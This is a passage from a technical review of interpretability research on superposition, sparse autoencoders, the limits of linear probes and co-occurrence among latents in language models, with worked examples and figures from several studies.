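Opposed pairs store two months per dimension and drop the rest, so they do badly until there are six dimensions, enough for all 12 months. The linear solution does well in two dimensions only because the features are correlated, and would capture 17 percent of the variance if they were independent. At six dimensions, opposed pairs have the lower error but twice the total squared length, 12 instead of 6. Strong enough weight decay can therefore preserve the linear solution after it has stopped giving the lowest error.

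On the circle, the difference of means for January points exactly along January's direction, because December and February pull it equally to either side. It is about 3.9 times as long as January's direction because the correlated months add to it. Steering with it still can't be precise, because adding it to an activation raises the readings for December and February 87 percent as much as it raises the reading for January, and no other direction in the plane separates January from both neighbours any better. This is a milder form of the collapse in the 2022 model, where a correlated pair ended up with a single direction. In both cases, the network keeps what the correlated features have in common and loses some of what distinguishes them.

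### Clusters and circles from Wikipedia text

Real word statistics produced similar arrangements. With 200 dimensions, the directions of the most frequent words formed groups by meaning, such as verbs, proper names and sports. With 800 dimensions the grouping weakened, but adding weight decay restored it.

The months formed a circle here too. In the Wikipedia blocks, January occurs more often with December and February than with August. No two months had directions at right angles, yet a linear decoder accounted for 98 percent of the variance in which months were present. "Christmas" and "summer" pointed towards the months they tend to occur with. "Christmas" alone produced an output of only about 0.2 instead of the correct 1, but in real blocks, words such as "December" and "day" raised it. If a block mentions all the months, their contributions to "Christmas" almost cancel, because their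 directions are spread around the circle.

Only some words depended on their neighbours in this way. In Prieto and colleagues' 800-dimensional network, a linear decoder could account for at least half of the variance for the 522 most frequent words, while 4,073 others needed a nonlinear decoder to reach that threshold. As the researchers added dimensions, the months moved to nearly right angles to one another while the rarer Roman numerals were still in an ordered arrangement.

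Words that the network reconstructed badly, with less than 30 percent of their variance explained, also formed sensible clusters. In the 200-dimensional network, the science words formed separate groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology, although the network could only partly reconstruct many of these words. Finding a concept's direction among those of related concepts is therefore evidence that the model represents the topic, but only weak evidence that it distinguishes the concept from the related ones.

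Whether such sharing is a failure depends on the goal. Shi and colleagues point out that it reduces the network's loss, but may count as a failure for a method meant to find a separate direction for each correlated property.

### Words that share a passage but not a token

The correlations in this experiment are between words in the same block, not at the same token. A single token can't be both "December" and "Christmas", so for features of the current word, the 2022 model suggests that the two directions would be opposed, or at least that positive overlap wouldn't help. The Wikipedia result can apply only to features that attention spreads along a passage, such as "this text has mentioned December".

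The researchers showed that a transformer can store such features in overlapping directions. They trained a two-layer transformer to output, at every token, the set of all words that had appeared in the text so far, and it developed the same semantic clusters and circle of months. However, predicting the next word doesn't require keeping track of every earlier word, so the experiment can't establish how much a language model stores features this way.

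The size of the effect also depends on block length, which the experimenters chose. With longer blocks, more words were on at once, fewer directions held most of the variance, and a linear decoder could recover more of the network's output. It's unclear which length would best match the information in one activation of a language model.

Finding similar circles in language models does not settle the matter, because a circle can form without any co-activation. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived the circle of months for word embeddings, which are simpler models that give each word one fixed vector. Training makes the inner product of two words' vectors approximately

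log[Pᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ)]

where Pᵢⱼ is how often the two words share a stretch of text, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are how often each occurs. For months, this number depends mainly on the time between them. A table of numbers with that property has sine and cosine waves as its principal components, and the slowest pair of waves draws a circle.

Karkada and colleagues then removed all co-occurrences between months from the statistics of English Wikipedia. The months still formed a circle in the right order in embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, which they plotted without the ambiguous word "May". The missing information came from other words. "Ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Adding a handful of strongly seasonal words to the months was enough to recover their order, but adding the words "one" to "seventeen" was not. So the months can form a circle even if no two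 of them share a passage. Karkada and colleagues found similar geometry in large language models, where the same explanation may apply.

A model can also develop a circle or a map because it has to calculate with one. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to predict which of eight compass directions leads from one American city to another, using the 1,000 most populous cities. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so the data contained no correlations between cities for the network to copy. The network still learned a map. A linear probe trained on some of the cities explained 98 percent of the variance in the coordinates of the others. Keeping only the coordinate directions lowered the network's accuracy from 98 to 93 percent, while removing only those directions lowered it to 22 percent.

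*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes incidental from structural overlap. Overlap is incidental when features that rarely occur together, such as "marine biology" and "abstract algebra", share dimensions to save space. It is structural when the shared dimensions reflect a real relation, as with the days of the week. A method that removes all overlap would also discard the structural kind.

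*The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) gives some evidence that co-occurrence is linked to geometry in a real language model, Google's Gemma-2-2B. Sparse autoencoder latents that were often active in the same 256-token blocks tended to have nearby directions, though they were not necessarily active on the same tokens.

### Measuring interference at single tokens

To measure how much an overlap matters at single tokens, Costa and Tolooshams use the formula described in words earlier:

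I = ρ · π · M

Here ρ is the overlap of two latents' directions, π is how often both are active, and M is the average product of their strengths when both are active. I is called the pair's effective interference.

Very different pairs can have the same I. Suppose one pair has an overlap of 0.1, is active together on 4 percent of tokens and has an average product of 2. Another has an overlap of 0.4, is active together on 0.02 percent of tokens and has an average product of 100. Both have an I of 0.008. If the two latents in each pair are equally strong, each adds about 0.14 to the other's reading when both are active in the first pair, and 4 in the second. A small constant could correct for most of the first effect but not for the second.

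The formula comes from the squared length of the autoencoder's reconstruction, which the researchers call its energy. On average,

energy = Σᵢ Eᵢ + 2 Σᵢ<ⱼ Iᵢⱼ

where Eᵢ is the energy that latent i would contribute by itself. A positive I is constructive, because the pair together has more energy than its two parts. A negative I is destructive.

The sparse autoencoders were trained on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a small open language model with 768-dimensional activations. Each autoencoder had 16,384 latents, of which about 40 were active per token. If all latents were equally common and activated independently, a given pair would be active together on only about six tokens in a million, so most overlaps would rarely have any effect.

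During training, the total squared overlap across the dictionary rose, while the total squared effective interference fell from its peak. The autoencoders were separating the directions of latents that were active together and letting other directions overlap. For the simplest design, in which the encoder and decoder use the same directions and there are no constants, a proof explains this. On a token where only latents i and j are active, one small training step of size η changes their overlap from ρ to about

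ρ − 2ηρ‖zᵢdᵢ − zⱼdⱼ‖²

where d is a latent's direction and z its strength. Each such token pushes the overlap towards zero, and a pair that is never active together gets no such push. The proof covers only two active latents and one token at a time, but the trained autoencoders, with 40 active latents, followed the same pattern.

More flexible designs kept some of the overlap. When the encoder had its own directions, pairs of latents that were often and strongly active together tended to have positively overlapping decoder directions, but the encoder direction for one latent was nearly at right angles to the decoder direction for the other. Similarly, the "cat" probe described earlier does not respond to "happy" even though the two feature directions overlap. An autoencoder can thus use overlapping directions to reconstruct activations and still detect each latent with little interference.

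If the encoder has to share the decoder's directions but can learn a constant for each latent, the constant can cancel the average interference. The theory predicts a value of

bᵢ = −Σⱼ≠ᵢ ρᵢⱼ × (average of zⱼ when i is active)

and the learned constants were close to it. Such a constant corrects only the average, so the reading is still too high on tokens with more help than usual and too low on tokens with less.

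In the autoencoders with separate encoders, the absolute values of the interactions between latents summed to about 40 to 50 percent of the reconstruction energy. Positive interactions outweighed negative ones, so the net contribution was roughly 15 to 25 percent. At the midpoints of both ranges, the latents individually would contribute about 80 of every 100 units of energy, positive interactions would add 32.5, and negative ones would remove 12.5. In the simplest design, large positive and negative interactions nearly cancelled, so a small net contribution doesn't mean that the latents hardly interact.

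The flexible designs also reconstructed the activations better. With 40 latents active per token, the simplest autoencoder of one type left 11.8 percent of the variance unexplained, while a version whose encoder had its own directions left 8.3 percent. This fits with constructive overlap being useful but doesn't prove it, since a freer encoder can also choose and measure its latents better. Autoencoders that other researchers had trained on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B generally had even more effective interference, so the pattern isn't limited to these training runs.

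Unlike the Wikipedia experiment, these measurements concern activations at single tokens, but they lack that experiment's known features. Costa and Tolooshams acknowledge that they measured interactions between learned latents rather than true concepts. The latents also vary between training runs. For the same type of autoencoder, total interference was similar across runs, but only about 9 percent of the latents in one run had a close match (cosine above 0.9) in another.

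They also warn that "constructive" refers only to the sign of an interaction, not to whether it improves the reconstruction or helps the language model. Suppose the model has a single active feature of strength 1, and the autoencoder represents it with two identical latents of strength 0.5. Each latent contributes 0.25 units of energy, and their interaction contributes the remaining 0.5. By this measure, half of the energy is constructive interference, even though the model has only one active feature.

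## How many concepts can be active before they cannot be read?

A probe can misread a feature even if all features are independent, simply because too many of them are active at once. Each active feature whose direction overlaps with the probe adds some interference, so the possible error grows with the density k. Garg and colleagues therefore split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation means that the activation is a weighted sum of feature directions, h = Σ zᵢvᵢ. Linear accessibility means that for each feature i there is a fixed vector bᵢ with

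|bᵢ·h − zᵢ| < ε

for every activation that has at most k active features. Here ε is the largest error one is willing to accept. Researchers often treat the two claims as equivalent, but a network can satisfy the first without satisfying the second.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, give an example small enough to work through by hand. Three features share two dimensions, and at most two are active at a time, with strengths between 0 and 1. Suppose their directions are 120 degrees apart, v₁ has length 2, and the other two have length 1. To read feature 1 without interference, a probe would have to be at right angles to both v₂ and v₃, and no direction in the plane is. A probe at right angles to v₂ alone gives the reading

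z₁ − z₃/2

which is correct as long as feature 3 is off, and too low when it is on.

The activation still contains enough information to recover all three strengths. The directions divide the plane into three wedges, and each pair of features produces activations only in the wedge between its two directions. The wedge containing h therefore identifies the active pair, and solving two equations gives the pair's strengths. This procedure is nonlinear because the equations depend on the wedge.

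### Dimensions needed for linear and nonlinear recovery

Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics that took shape around 2006, extends this idea to many dimensions. Its standard method considers every list of strengths that would produce the observed activation and picks the one with the smallest total size. If the feature directions are suitably random, this recovers any k active features out of m exactly, provided that the number of dimensions is at least a constant times

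k · log(m/k)

This is roughly the amount of information needed to specify which k of the m features are active, which is about k·log₂(m/k) bits.

Linear recovery needs more room. Garg and colleagues proved that it takes at least a constant times

(k²/log k) · log(m/k)

dimensions, and that a constant times k²·log m is enough. The square comes from the worst case, in which all k active features push a reading in the same direction. To keep the total error below ε, each feature can contribute only about ε/k. Two random directions in d dimensions typically have an overlap of about 1/√d, so d has to grow with k²/ε².

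The lower bound is harder to prove because a probe need not point along the feature it reads. The proof puts the inner products of all m probes with all m feature directions in a square table, whose diagonal entries must be close to 1 and whose rank is at most d. If d is too small, the off-diagonal entries can't all be small, and some probe responds noticeably to at least 2k other features. At least k of those shift its reading in the same direction, and their combined effect exceeds ε.

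Linear probes can read features whose directions overlap, as the cat probe did. Garg and colleagues give an extreme example, a set of feature directions that are all nearly parallel but still readable by linear probes. They also show that adding a constant and an activation function to the probe hardly increases the number of features it can handle. This result is relevant to sparse autoencoders because their standard encoders have exactly this form.

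Barin-Pacela and colleagues put numbers into the two formulas for a model with a million features, 100 of them active at once. With natural logarithms and both constants set to 1, the results are

nonlinear: 100 × ln(10,000) ≈ 920 dimensions

linear: (100²/ln 100) × ln(10,000) ≈ 20,000 dimensions

A common width for a language model's activations is 4,096, which is enough for nonlinear recovery but not for linear recovery. One can also ask what density would just fit into 4,096 dimensions. The answer depends on the constants, which nobody knows for a real model:

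| Constant in the formula | Largest k, nonlinear | Largest k, linear |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | about 1,220 | about 58 |
| 1 | about 545 | about 38 |
| 2 | about 246 | about 25 |

In simulations of nonlinear recovery, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that a constant of about 2 fits best. For linear recovery, the constant depends heavily on ε. In the version of the bound that guarantees success, halving the acceptable error quadruples the number of dimensions.

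The published example also falls outside the theorem's conditions. The proof of the lower bound requires ε to exceed √5·k^1.5/√m, which is about 2.2 for a million features with 100 active, more than twice the strength of a fully active feature. However, a cruder argument leads to the same conclusion, that 4,096 dimensions are too few for linear probes to read every combination of 100 features. In d dimensions, the probes' responses to each feature form a table of rank at most d. If every reading is accurate to within 1/2, the table's m diagonal entries are all at least 1/2, so the squares of all its entries add up to at least m²/(4d). The same accuracy limits the sum of squares in each row to about 28, so d must be at least about 9,000.

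### What changes for typical inputs

Reading every combination is a severe requirement. A million features allow roughly 10^442 combinations of 100, and a model will only ever encounter a tiny share of them. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, asks instead how many dimensions are enough for one given set of active features. If the directions are random, some of the active features push a reading up and others push it down, so the total interference grows with √k instead of k. The required number of dimensions then grows with k instead of k². Without noise, it is enough that

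d ≥ (2k/ε²) · ln(2m/δ)

where δ is the probability that at least one of the m readings is off by more than ε.

Unlike the worst-case lower bound, this formula has an explicit constant. For a million features, 100 of them active, an error of at most 1/2 and a failure probability of 1 percent, it gives about 15,300 dimensions. The corresponding calculation for every combination of active features, using the constants from Garg and colleagues' proof, gives about 2.2 million dimensions, which is useless because it exceeds one dimension per feature. At a width of 4,096, Vompa's formula guarantees success up to k = 26 active features. Larger values may also work, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Vompa's simulations show that it is somewhat conservative.

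Linear readings can still be useful even if the guarantee fails. With random directions, the interference in one reading has a standard deviation of about √(k/d), which is 0.16 for 100 active features in 4,096 dimensions. If every active feature has a strength of exactly 1 and a probe marks a feature as present when its reading is above 0.5, an absent feature is marked as present only about 0.07 percent of the time. A researcher who tested one such probe on equal numbers of positive and negative examples would find it almost perfect. But a million probes would mark about 690 absent features as present, alongside the 100 that are.

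Raising the threshold to 0.75 would cut the false reports to about one per activation, but the probes would miss five or six of the 100 active features. They would miss weak features most often, since a feature with a strength of 0.4 would almost never exceed the threshold. Density therefore affects a search for every active feature much more than a test for one strong, common concept.

All of this assumes that feature directions are random and unrelated to which features are active together. The experiments with word statistics showed that training can give related directions to features that occur together, and their interference then adds up instead of cancelling. Vompa describes the connection to large language models as speculative. The guarantee also helps little with unusual combinations, such as Vompa's example of "Christmas in July", which a model would have to represent without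 the usual support from "December".

### Estimates of density in real models

Whether linear recovery fails in practice depends on k, which nobody has measured directly in a large language model. The most obvious estimate is the L0 of a sparse autoencoder. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) uses an L0 of 32, as does Vompa for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, and *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses 128. If the constants are set to 1, linear recovery in 4,096 dimensions would work at 32 and fail at 128.

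But an autoencoder's L0 is partly its trainer's choice. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested what happens when that choice doesn't match the data. They generated activations from 50 features at right angles to each other, with 11 active on average, and trained autoencoders with an L0 of 5, 11 and 18. Only the autoencoder with an L0 of 11 found all the true directions. Many latents were still correct at 18, but none were at 5.

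A researcher who chose the autoencoder with the lower reconstruction error would have picked the wrong one. With both at an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the one with the true directions had 4.88.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a different check, the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of latent directions. In their toy data, it was lowest when the L0 was correct. In Gemma-2-2B, it indicated the same L0 as the autoencoders' performance with probes limited to a few latents. They conclude that most commonly used autoencoders have too low an L0, which would mean that real activations are denser than the published figures suggest. I would be wary of estimating k from this, though.

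The check assumes that the true directions are nearly at right angles. If correlated features have overlapping directions, the L0 with the lowest cosine similarity may not match the true density.

A single L0 value also hides a lot of variation. *Priors in Time* (2025) points out that standard autoencoders assume the same distribution of active latents at every position, although the number of active concepts grows as a text goes on. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) warns that a plain count can include latents whose activation is tiny but not zero. Even an accurate count of latents isn't a count of concepts. *Beyond a Bag of Features* made controlled changes to the meaning of texts and found that the set of active latents did not change correspondingly.

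Some latents are active on a large share of tokens. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports recurring examples in GPT-2 small. One, active on about 40 percent of tokens, is stronger later in the text. Another, active on about 35 percent, is stronger earlier on. A third, active on about 20 percent, responds to repetition. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) lists six latents for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that are active on 93.5 to 96.7 percent of tokens. One is automatically labelled "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts", which can't be right for a latent active on nearly every token.

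In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether frequently active latents are accidents of training. Using layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B, they took the latents that were active on more than 10 percent of tokens, removed from the activations the dimensions these latents span, and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. The new autoencoder learned far fewer frequent latents. When they instead removed the dimensions spanned by an equal number of rarer latents, the frequent ones came back. This is good evidence that the frequent latents reflect something in the model's activations.

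Many of these features came in pairs with opposite directions. Each pair appears to represent a single quantity that can be positive or negative, such as a token's position in its sentence or the uncertainty of the next-token prediction. Such quantities are present in every activation, so they don't fit the assumption that features are usually off, and they add interference at every token.

Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) made an earlier attempt to measure density in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*. They used a slower, iterative method instead of a sparse autoencoder to split activations into directions. They then divided the total strength of the active directions by the largest strength, with a penalty for reconstruction error. If all active features are equally strong and the reconstruction is perfect, the result is k, the number of active features. On artificial data, the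 estimate was accurate up to about 20 active features and then levelled off.

In several small models, the results for the first layer, which represents single tokens without context, were within the measure's accurate range. In four small BERT models, the first and last layers had the fewest active features. But the measure levels off at 20, so it can't distinguish 30 active features from 300, and the case for or against linear recovery at a width of 4,096 depends on that difference.

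The scores of ordinary probes also count against the simplest picture of sparse features. If features are sparse, a probe for a rare concept should return a large value on the few tokens where the concept is present and only interference on the rest. In practice, interpretability researchers typically see non-negligible scores on most tokens. High density could explain this, since the standard deviation of the interference in 4,096 dimensions would reach about half of a full reading at k = 1,000. But the probe might also respond to several features, as a difference of means does when its examples are unbalanced, or the concept might really be present throughout the text. The scores therefore do not establish the value of k.

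### New combinations of known concepts

Barin-Pacela and colleagues studied what happens when familiar features occur together for the first time. In the example with three features in two dimensions, the training data contain features 1 and 2 together and features 2 and 3 together, but features 1 and 3 occur together only in the test data. The task is to determine whether the strength of feature 1 is above 1/2.

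With the directions 120 degrees apart, the probe that computes z₁ − z₃/2 classifies the training data perfectly, because feature 3 is never on there when feature 1 is. When the two are on together, the probe misses half of the cases in which feature 1 is above 1/2, and its accuracy drops to 75 percent. A third dimension would allow a probe at right angles to both v₂ and v₃, which would work on all three pairs. This failure therefore requires both training data that lacks a pair and too few dimensions.

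A sparse autoencoder did no better on the new pair. With an extra encoder layer, it recovered the strengths almost perfectly on the training pairs, but it mapped every activation from the new pair to one of the training combinations.

The larger experiments used between 50 and 10,000 features with random directions, usually with 10 active at a time. Feature 1 occurred only with features from the first half of the list in the training data, and only with features from the second half in the test. The researchers compared linear probes and several types of sparse autoencoder with the FISTA algorithm. FISTA starts with all feature strengths at zero, then repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the unexplained part of the activation and shrinks them all slightly towards zero, for a hundred or more rounds. Because it fits each activation from scratch, it has no encoder that could come to depend on the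 feature combinations in the training data.

When the researchers gave FISTA the true feature directions, a classifier using its output was about 97 percent accurate on the new combinations at every size they tested. This result shows that the activations contained the necessary information and that superposition alone did not cause the failures.

Because the directions in a real model are unknown, the researchers also tested a version that learns them by alternating between estimating the strengths with FISTA and updating the directions. With 100 features in 47 dimensions and at least 1,000 training examples, this version was 88 percent accurate on new combinations, compared with 68 percent for a linear probe. The sparse autoencoders were less accurate than the probe. Adding training examples, up to 100,000, didn't help them much, and one type got worse.

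The researchers kept each autoencoder's learned directions and replaced its encoder with FISTA to find out which part caused the errors. They matched each latent to a feature, then measured the average correlation between the recovered and true strengths. Most autoencoders scored between about 0.15 and 0.4 with either encoder, while the method that learned its own directions scored between about 0.75 and 0.95. Correcting the lengths of the learned directions made no difference, so the error was in where they pointed.

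The TopK autoencoder, which keeps a fixed number of latents active, was an exception. With 100 features, it learned directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.93 to the true ones. It scored about 0.87 on new combinations with FISTA as its encoder. But only about half of the latents that its own encoder activated were correct, so the encoder was a large part of the problem in this case.

At 5,000 features, neither the autoencoders nor the alternating method found good directions, with cosine similarities of only about 0.2 to 0.35. The TopK autoencoder activated the right number of latents, but only 3 percent of them were correct. The figure of 920 dimensions assumes that the directions are already known, so these results limit its practical value. A language model plausibly has far more than 5,000 features, and finding their directions may be harder than reading them.

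The researchers then compared the methods on two language models, using eight text classification tasks such as identifying a person's profession from a biography or the topic of a news story. The table gives the average accuracy in percent:

| Model | Linear probe on activations | Sparse autoencoder | FISTA with learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layer 4 | 92.21 | 92.21 | 92.38 |
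| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 95.62 | 94.63 | 95.79 |

On Gemma-2-2B, FISTA was more accurate than the autoencoder on all eight tasks and the probe on six. The methods ranked in the same order as in the smaller artificial experiments, but FISTA's advantage over the linear probe was only 0.2 percentage points. If density made these concepts hard to read linearly, a nonlinear method with good directions should have had a larger advantage. However, the tasks involve broad properties of a text, and the test texts came from the same distribution as the training texts. No public benchmark holds out particular combinations of concepts in natural language, so the failure on new combinations remains untested in real models.

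In Vompa's tests on Qwen3-4B, the choice of nonlinear method also seemed to matter. Replacing one layer's activations with a standard one-step autoencoder's reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss by 0.100. The increase was only 0.041 with an encoder that picks one latent at a time and subtracts its contribution before picking the next, but 0.132 with an encoder that revises all its latents together in 16 rounds. Vompa attributes the difference to a few extremely strong latents, which the one-at-a-time method can remove before it looks for weaker ones.

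## Which concepts are active together in real models?

In toy models, the damage depends on which features occur together and how often. Researchers cannot count a language model's features directly, so they count the latents of sparse autoencoders. They run text through the model, record which latents are active, and look for pairs that are active together more or less often than expected by chance. Most latents in these counts are not strongly associated with any other. The rest often form small groups with recognisable meanings, such as days of the week or expressions of quantity. The autoencoder and the text both affect the counts, so it is hard to say how much of this pattern comes from the model itself.

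### Correcting for chance

Suppose a researcher runs a million tokens through a model and gets these (invented) counts for latents A and B:

| | B active | B inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A active | 4,000 | 16,000 | 20,000 |
| A inactive | 6,000 | 974,000 | 980,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Out of one million tokens, concept A is active on 2 percent and concept B on 1 percent. If they were independent, both would be active on 0.02 × 0.01 of the tokens, which is 200 tokens. They are active together on 4,000 tokens, 20 times as many.

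For rare latents, a handful of tokens can make this ratio enormous, so most researchers prefer scores with fixed limits. Jaccard similarity divides the tokens with both latents by the tokens with at least one, which gives 4,000/26,000, or 0.15. The overlap coefficient divides by the total for the rarer latent and gives 0.40. The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

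φ = [P(A and B) − P(A)P(B)] / √[P(A)(1 − P(A)) P(B)(1 − P(B))]

Here it is 0.27. Of these three scores, only phi subtracts the co-occurrence expected by chance. The next table compares A and B with two other pairs. The first is two unrelated latents, each active on half of all tokens. The second is "preposition of place" and "preposition", with the same invented frequencies as before, 4 and 12 percent.

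| Measure | A and B | Unrelated, common | Preposition of place and preposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate / chance rate | 20 | 1 | 8.3 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Overlap coefficient | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Phi coefficient | 0.27 | 0 | 0.55 |

Jaccard similarity gives the unrelated pair a higher score than A and B, and the same score as a pair in which one concept implies the other. This matters in practice because some latents are active on a large share of tokens.

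### Clusters in GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom counted how often autoencoder latents were active on the same token. For layer 8 of GPT-2 small, they used autoencoders of seven widths, from 768 to 49,152 latents, and about two million tokens of text. They treated a latent as active only if its activation exceeded 1.5. They also studied several layers of Gemma-2-2B.

The observed rates were more spread out than expected under independence. Many pairs occurred together less often than expected, and some more often. Pairs that occurred together more often than expected became less common as the autoencoders got wider.

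To find groups, they linked every pair of latents that occurred together, weighted each link by Jaccard similarity, and deleted the weakest links until no connected group had more than 200 latents. Most latents ended up with no links, and a small fraction formed clusters. In wider autoencoders, the clusters were smaller and contained a smaller share of the latents, although that share eventually levelled off. In Gemma-2-2B, the average cluster was also smaller when L0 was lower.

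Clarke and colleagues describe the unlinked latents as independent, which is too strong, because a latent without links may still have many correlations below the cut-off. The cut-off also differs between autoencoders because it depends on the size of the largest group. A group of 200 latents is a quarter of the narrowest autoencoder but only 0.4 percent of the widest.

Widening an autoencoder also makes any given pair of latents less likely to co-occur by chance. In GPT-2 small, the number of active latents settled at about 30 per token as width increased. If 30 equally common latents were active at every width, a given pair would be active together by chance on one token in about 650 with 768 latents, and on one in 2.7 million with 49,152. At the widest setting, that is less than once in the whole sample, so the count can't show whether a typical pair co-occurs less often than chance. The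 drop in pairs that co-occur above the chance rate is therefore better evidence than the drop in raw co-occurrence.

Some clusters of latents appear to combine parts into a meaning. One cluster in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B is active at the word "of" in expressions of quantity. A central latent is active in every case, and others respond to "one of", "some of" and "all of". The phrase "most of" activates the "some of" and "all of" latents together. The balance shifts gradually from the "some of" latent, which is stronger for "many of", to the "all of" latent, which is stronger for "almost all of". An autoencoder with an L0 of 22 instead of about 80 had a similar cluster with more distinct categories, so the amount of mixing depends partly on the autoencoder's settings.

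In layer 0 of GPT-2 small, a cluster of eight latents includes one for each day of the week. Examining the latents together shows that the eighth marks any day whose token has no leading space, though on its own it looks like a second latent for Tuesday.

In another cluster, in layer 8, five latents together indicate a character's position in the last part of a web address. Clarke and colleagues suspect that a wider autoencoder could give each position its own latent. If so, the composition comes from a shortage of latents and may not reflect anything in the model.

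Other clusters form at ambiguous words. In GPT-2 small, separate latents respond to "how" when it expresses degree ("how difficult this issue is"), when it expresses manner, and when it asks about someone's state. Several of these latents are active together in phrases such as "how I train you", which could be a question or part of a statement. In Gemma-2-2B, a cluster at the possessive apostrophe distinguishes named people, generic people such as "the sellers", and things.

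Clarke and colleagues suggest that such mixtures could measure a model's uncertainty about meaning. When the model processes "how", it has not yet read "I train you", so any uncertainty would have to be about what comes next. The mixture might instead represent an intermediate point on a continuous scale, with no uncertainty involved.

The researchers found the Gemma examples by searching clusters of five to seven latents for ones that made sense, so the examples show that interpretable clusters exist but not how common they are. The method also misses related latents. A cluster for number words in layer 0 covered "two" to "ten" but not "one", although the latent for "one" was the closest to a linear probe's direction for number words.

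### Co-occurrence and the layout of directions

*The Geometry of Concepts* tested the link between co-occurrence and geometry on an autoencoder with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 41, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The text was 50,000 documents from The Pile, a large public collection. Two latents counted as co-occurring if both had an activation above 1 somewhere in the same block of 256 tokens. The researchers grouped the latents by co-occurrence alone, then compared the groups with the latents' directions.

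With the number of groups set to two, one group was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose group mostly split into one group active on short messages and dialogue and another active on scientific papers.

Two tests measured whether latents that occur together also have similar directions. The first grouped the latents again by the cosine similarity of their directions and measured how well the two groupings agreed. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above the level for shuffled labels. The second used a classifier trained to predict a latent's co-occurrence group from its direction, and its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above the level for random directions. Of the five co-occurrence measures tested, phi gave the best match.

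These figures rule out chance, but they do not measure how strong the link is. With thousands of latents, even a weak link can be many standard deviations from zero.

The long blocks also limit the result. A latent that is active at random on one token in a thousand appears in about 23 percent of blocks, so two such latents share 5 percent of blocks but only one token in a million. Phi corrects for this chance overlap but not for shared subject matter. Latents for closing brackets and for variable names both appear in blocks of code, so they have a high phi even if they are never active on the same token. The finding is therefore more about which latents share a topic than about which are active together on one token.

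For smaller groups of latents, direction was a poor guide in a small test of nine latents. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied single tokens in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. They took three latents each for colours, days of the week and temperature, and checked which measures would sort them into the right groups. The probability that one latent is active given another worked well, but cosine similarity between directions and the correlation between activation strengths did not. This is compatible with the result for larger groups, since code and prose may occupy different regions while the latents for a single concept point in different directions.

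Another measure that worked well was the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets:

P(s) ∝ exp(Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ)

Here sᵢ is 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it is not, and hᵢ accounts for how common the latent is. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is the dependence between latents i and j that remains after accounting for all the others. For example, a latent for legal text might make latents for formal tone and long sentences more likely to be active. Those two would be correlated, but their coupling would be close to zero if legal text explained the whole correlation.

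Bhalla and colleagues grouped latents by these couplings and found groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and an unexpected one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Negative couplings were also useful. For example, latents for Monday and Tuesday belong to one concept but are rarely active on the same token, so a search for frequent pairs alone could miss their connection.

The largest model in these counts is Llama 3.3 70B. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used 61,521 labelled latents from its layer 50 and counted pairs by document. Their score was normalised pointwise mutual information:

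log[P(i and j) / (P(i)P(j))] / −log P(i and j)

The score is 0 for independent latents and 1 for latents that always occur together. For A and B above, it is 0.54. The researchers looked for pairs that scored above 0.6 but had dissimilar labels. In 5,000 documents from The Pile, latents for questions and answers occurred with latents for software, and latents for biography occurred with latents for lists of categories. In 5,000 internet comments, latents for offensive language occurred with latents for race, gender and religion.

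The researchers traced the first pairing to discussions in the style of the question-and-answer site StackExchange, and the second to Wikipedia articles. Both sites are major sources of The Pile. The researchers were using Llama to study the texts, so these correlations are findings about the data.

### How the autoencoder affects the counts

Training pushes an autoencoder to keep few latents active, which can hide co-occurrence. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) notes that common designs set weak latents to zero, either below a fixed threshold or outside the k largest, so a barely active latent can drop out for a single token and return at the next. If each latent in a pair independently drops out on a tenth of the tokens they share, the count misses 19 percent of their co-occurrences. Keeping exactly k latents also reduces co-occurrence, because each active latent leaves one fewer place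 for the others, but this effect is small. With k = 64 and 16,384 equally common latents, it lowers the chance that a given pair is active together by about 1.6 percent.

The autoencoder may also combine features that often occur together, as in the toy experiments. In *SynthSAEBench*, as the features became more correlated, most autoencoder designs reconstructed the artificial activations better but detected the features less accurately. This is consistent with the autoencoders mixing correlated features, although correlation had milder effects than superposition. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) analyses a different training method and finds that it recovers all the features only if their co-occurrence stays below a threshold. The features that co-occur most strongly may therefore be the most likely to be missing from the counts.

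An autoencoder can also create dependence. For example, Sun and colleagues found opposed pairs of latents. A co-activation count would record each pair as two mutually exclusive concepts, even though the model represents a single quantity.

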